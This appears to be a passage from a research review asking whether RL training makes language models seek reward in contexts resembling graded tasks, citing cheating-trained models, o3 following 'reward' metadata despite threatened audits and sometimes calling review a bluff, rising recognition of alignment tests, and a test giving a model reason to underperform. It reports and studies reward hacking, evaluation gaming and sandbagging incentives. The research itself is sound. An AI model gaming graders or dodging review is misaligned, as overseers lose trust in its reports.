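The two hypotheses may be compatible if training reinforces reward-seeking itself, and the model then seeks reward in contexts that look like graded tasks. Similarity would determine whether the model thinks about reward and, if it does, expected reward would determine how it acts. Højmark and colleagues allow for this, noting that a model might reason about graders on tasks that resemble its RL training but not in ordinary chat.

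If this account is right, RL should increase reward-seeking most in contexts that resemble the training tasks, and a model should sometimes miss opportunities for reward in contexts that do not look graded.

The larger increase in specification gaming on coding tasks fits the first prediction, with the reservations already given. Models trained to cheat provide evidence on both predictions. Højmark and colleagues tested two such models, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with RL on coding tasks. On one style choice in short Python tasks, the cheating version of GPT-OSS-120B had an average grader gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The documents did not mention the exploits that the models had learned, so training had increased more than the use of those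 exploits.

By contrast, Yudelson and Ivanov's cheating versions of the same two models often missed easy exploits on unfamiliar kinds of task. The findings are compatible if reward-seeking grew mainly in coding contexts.

The number test also gives some support. The late o3 checkpoint followed the metadata when the field was named something like "reward", "score" or "grade", but not when it was called "cost" or "loss", so it was responding to the field's meaning and not just its presence. But it was less sensitive to consequences than a careful reward-maximiser should be. It still sometimes followed the metadata when the prompt stated that an audit was almost certain, or that a human would review its reasoning. This looks more like a strong habit than a calculation, although the model sometimes reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff.

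Other results fit this account less well. Højmark and colleagues found a clear rise in the grader gap on short Python tasks but a smaller and less certain one on agentic coding exercises, which also resemble RL tasks. This is weak evidence against the account, because the model may have recalled the documents less often in the agentic setting. OpenAI found that the rate at which o3 recognised alignment tests as tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during RL that included no alignment tasks. Similarity of topic would not predict this rise, but a broader kind of similarity could, because the tests resemble training tasks in having goals, rules and a possible score.

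Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. Most of these conversations probably look less like graded tasks than evaluations do. But the deployed models had also received safety training, which could explain the low rates instead.

### Separating similarity from usefulness

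The cleanest test would vary similarity and usefulness independently in one experiment and measure the behaviour before and after RL. We found no study that does this, but several vary one factor while holding the other roughly constant.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (*The Generalization Spectrum*, 2026) made problems look less like the originals while keeping the same solution useful. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 competition programming problems, using either RL or SFT. They then tested it on the same problems in another programming language, on problems with a new story but the same solution, and on different problems. The table compares trained models that had learned the original problems about equally well.

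| Test problem | Solved before training | Solved after RL | Solved after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 26% | 71% | 69% |
| Same problem in C++ instead of Python | 24% | 63% | 44% |
| New story, same solution | 29% | 43% | 29% |
| Different problem of the same type | 24% | 32% | 18% |
| Problem chosen without matching | 22% | 34% | 20% |

After RL, the model improved by nearly 40 percentage points when only the programming language changed, but by 14 points when the story changed too. The learned solution would have worked equally well in both cases, so usefulness cannot explain the drop. The obscurity of the new stories doesn't explain it either, because the untrained model solved 63% of the retold versions when Zhang and colleagues put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This is good evidence that lower similarity reduces transfer even when usefulness is constant,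 although it concerns a skill rather than a habit.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) did roughly the reverse, keeping the task similar but changing which response was correct. In one task, a model learned to navigate using absolute directions, such as "east", and then had to use relative ones, such as "left". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that RL raised accuracy under the new rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT reduced it to 1.3%. The SFT model kept giving absolute directions, as a simple similarity account predicts, but the RL model followed the new rule. Since most of the behaviours at issue come from RL, this counts against the similarity hypothesis. However, the original model could already apply the new rule most of the time, so RL only had to improve its navigation without disturbing that ability.

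OpenAI also reversed the incentive in a test scenario. In the default version, a high score would block the model's deployment, so it had a reason to do badly on purpose. In the other version, a low score would block deployment. Over o3's RL run, reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly only in the default version. The two prompts were otherwise nearly identical, so the difference probably reflects the incentive. However, this result concerns how much the model reasoned about the evaluation, and the incentive involved deployment rather than reward.

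Højmark and colleagues' method could combine both kinds of variation. Researchers could train two copies of a model on opposite facts about graders, then test them in contexts ranging from a coding exercise with visible tests to a private letter of condolence. If only similarity to the trained context matters, the copies should behave alike in every context. If models pursue reward everywhere, the copies should differ by about the same amount in every context. If reward-seeking is a habit tied to graded tasks, the copies should differ greatly on the coding exercise and less as the contexts look less like something a grader would score.
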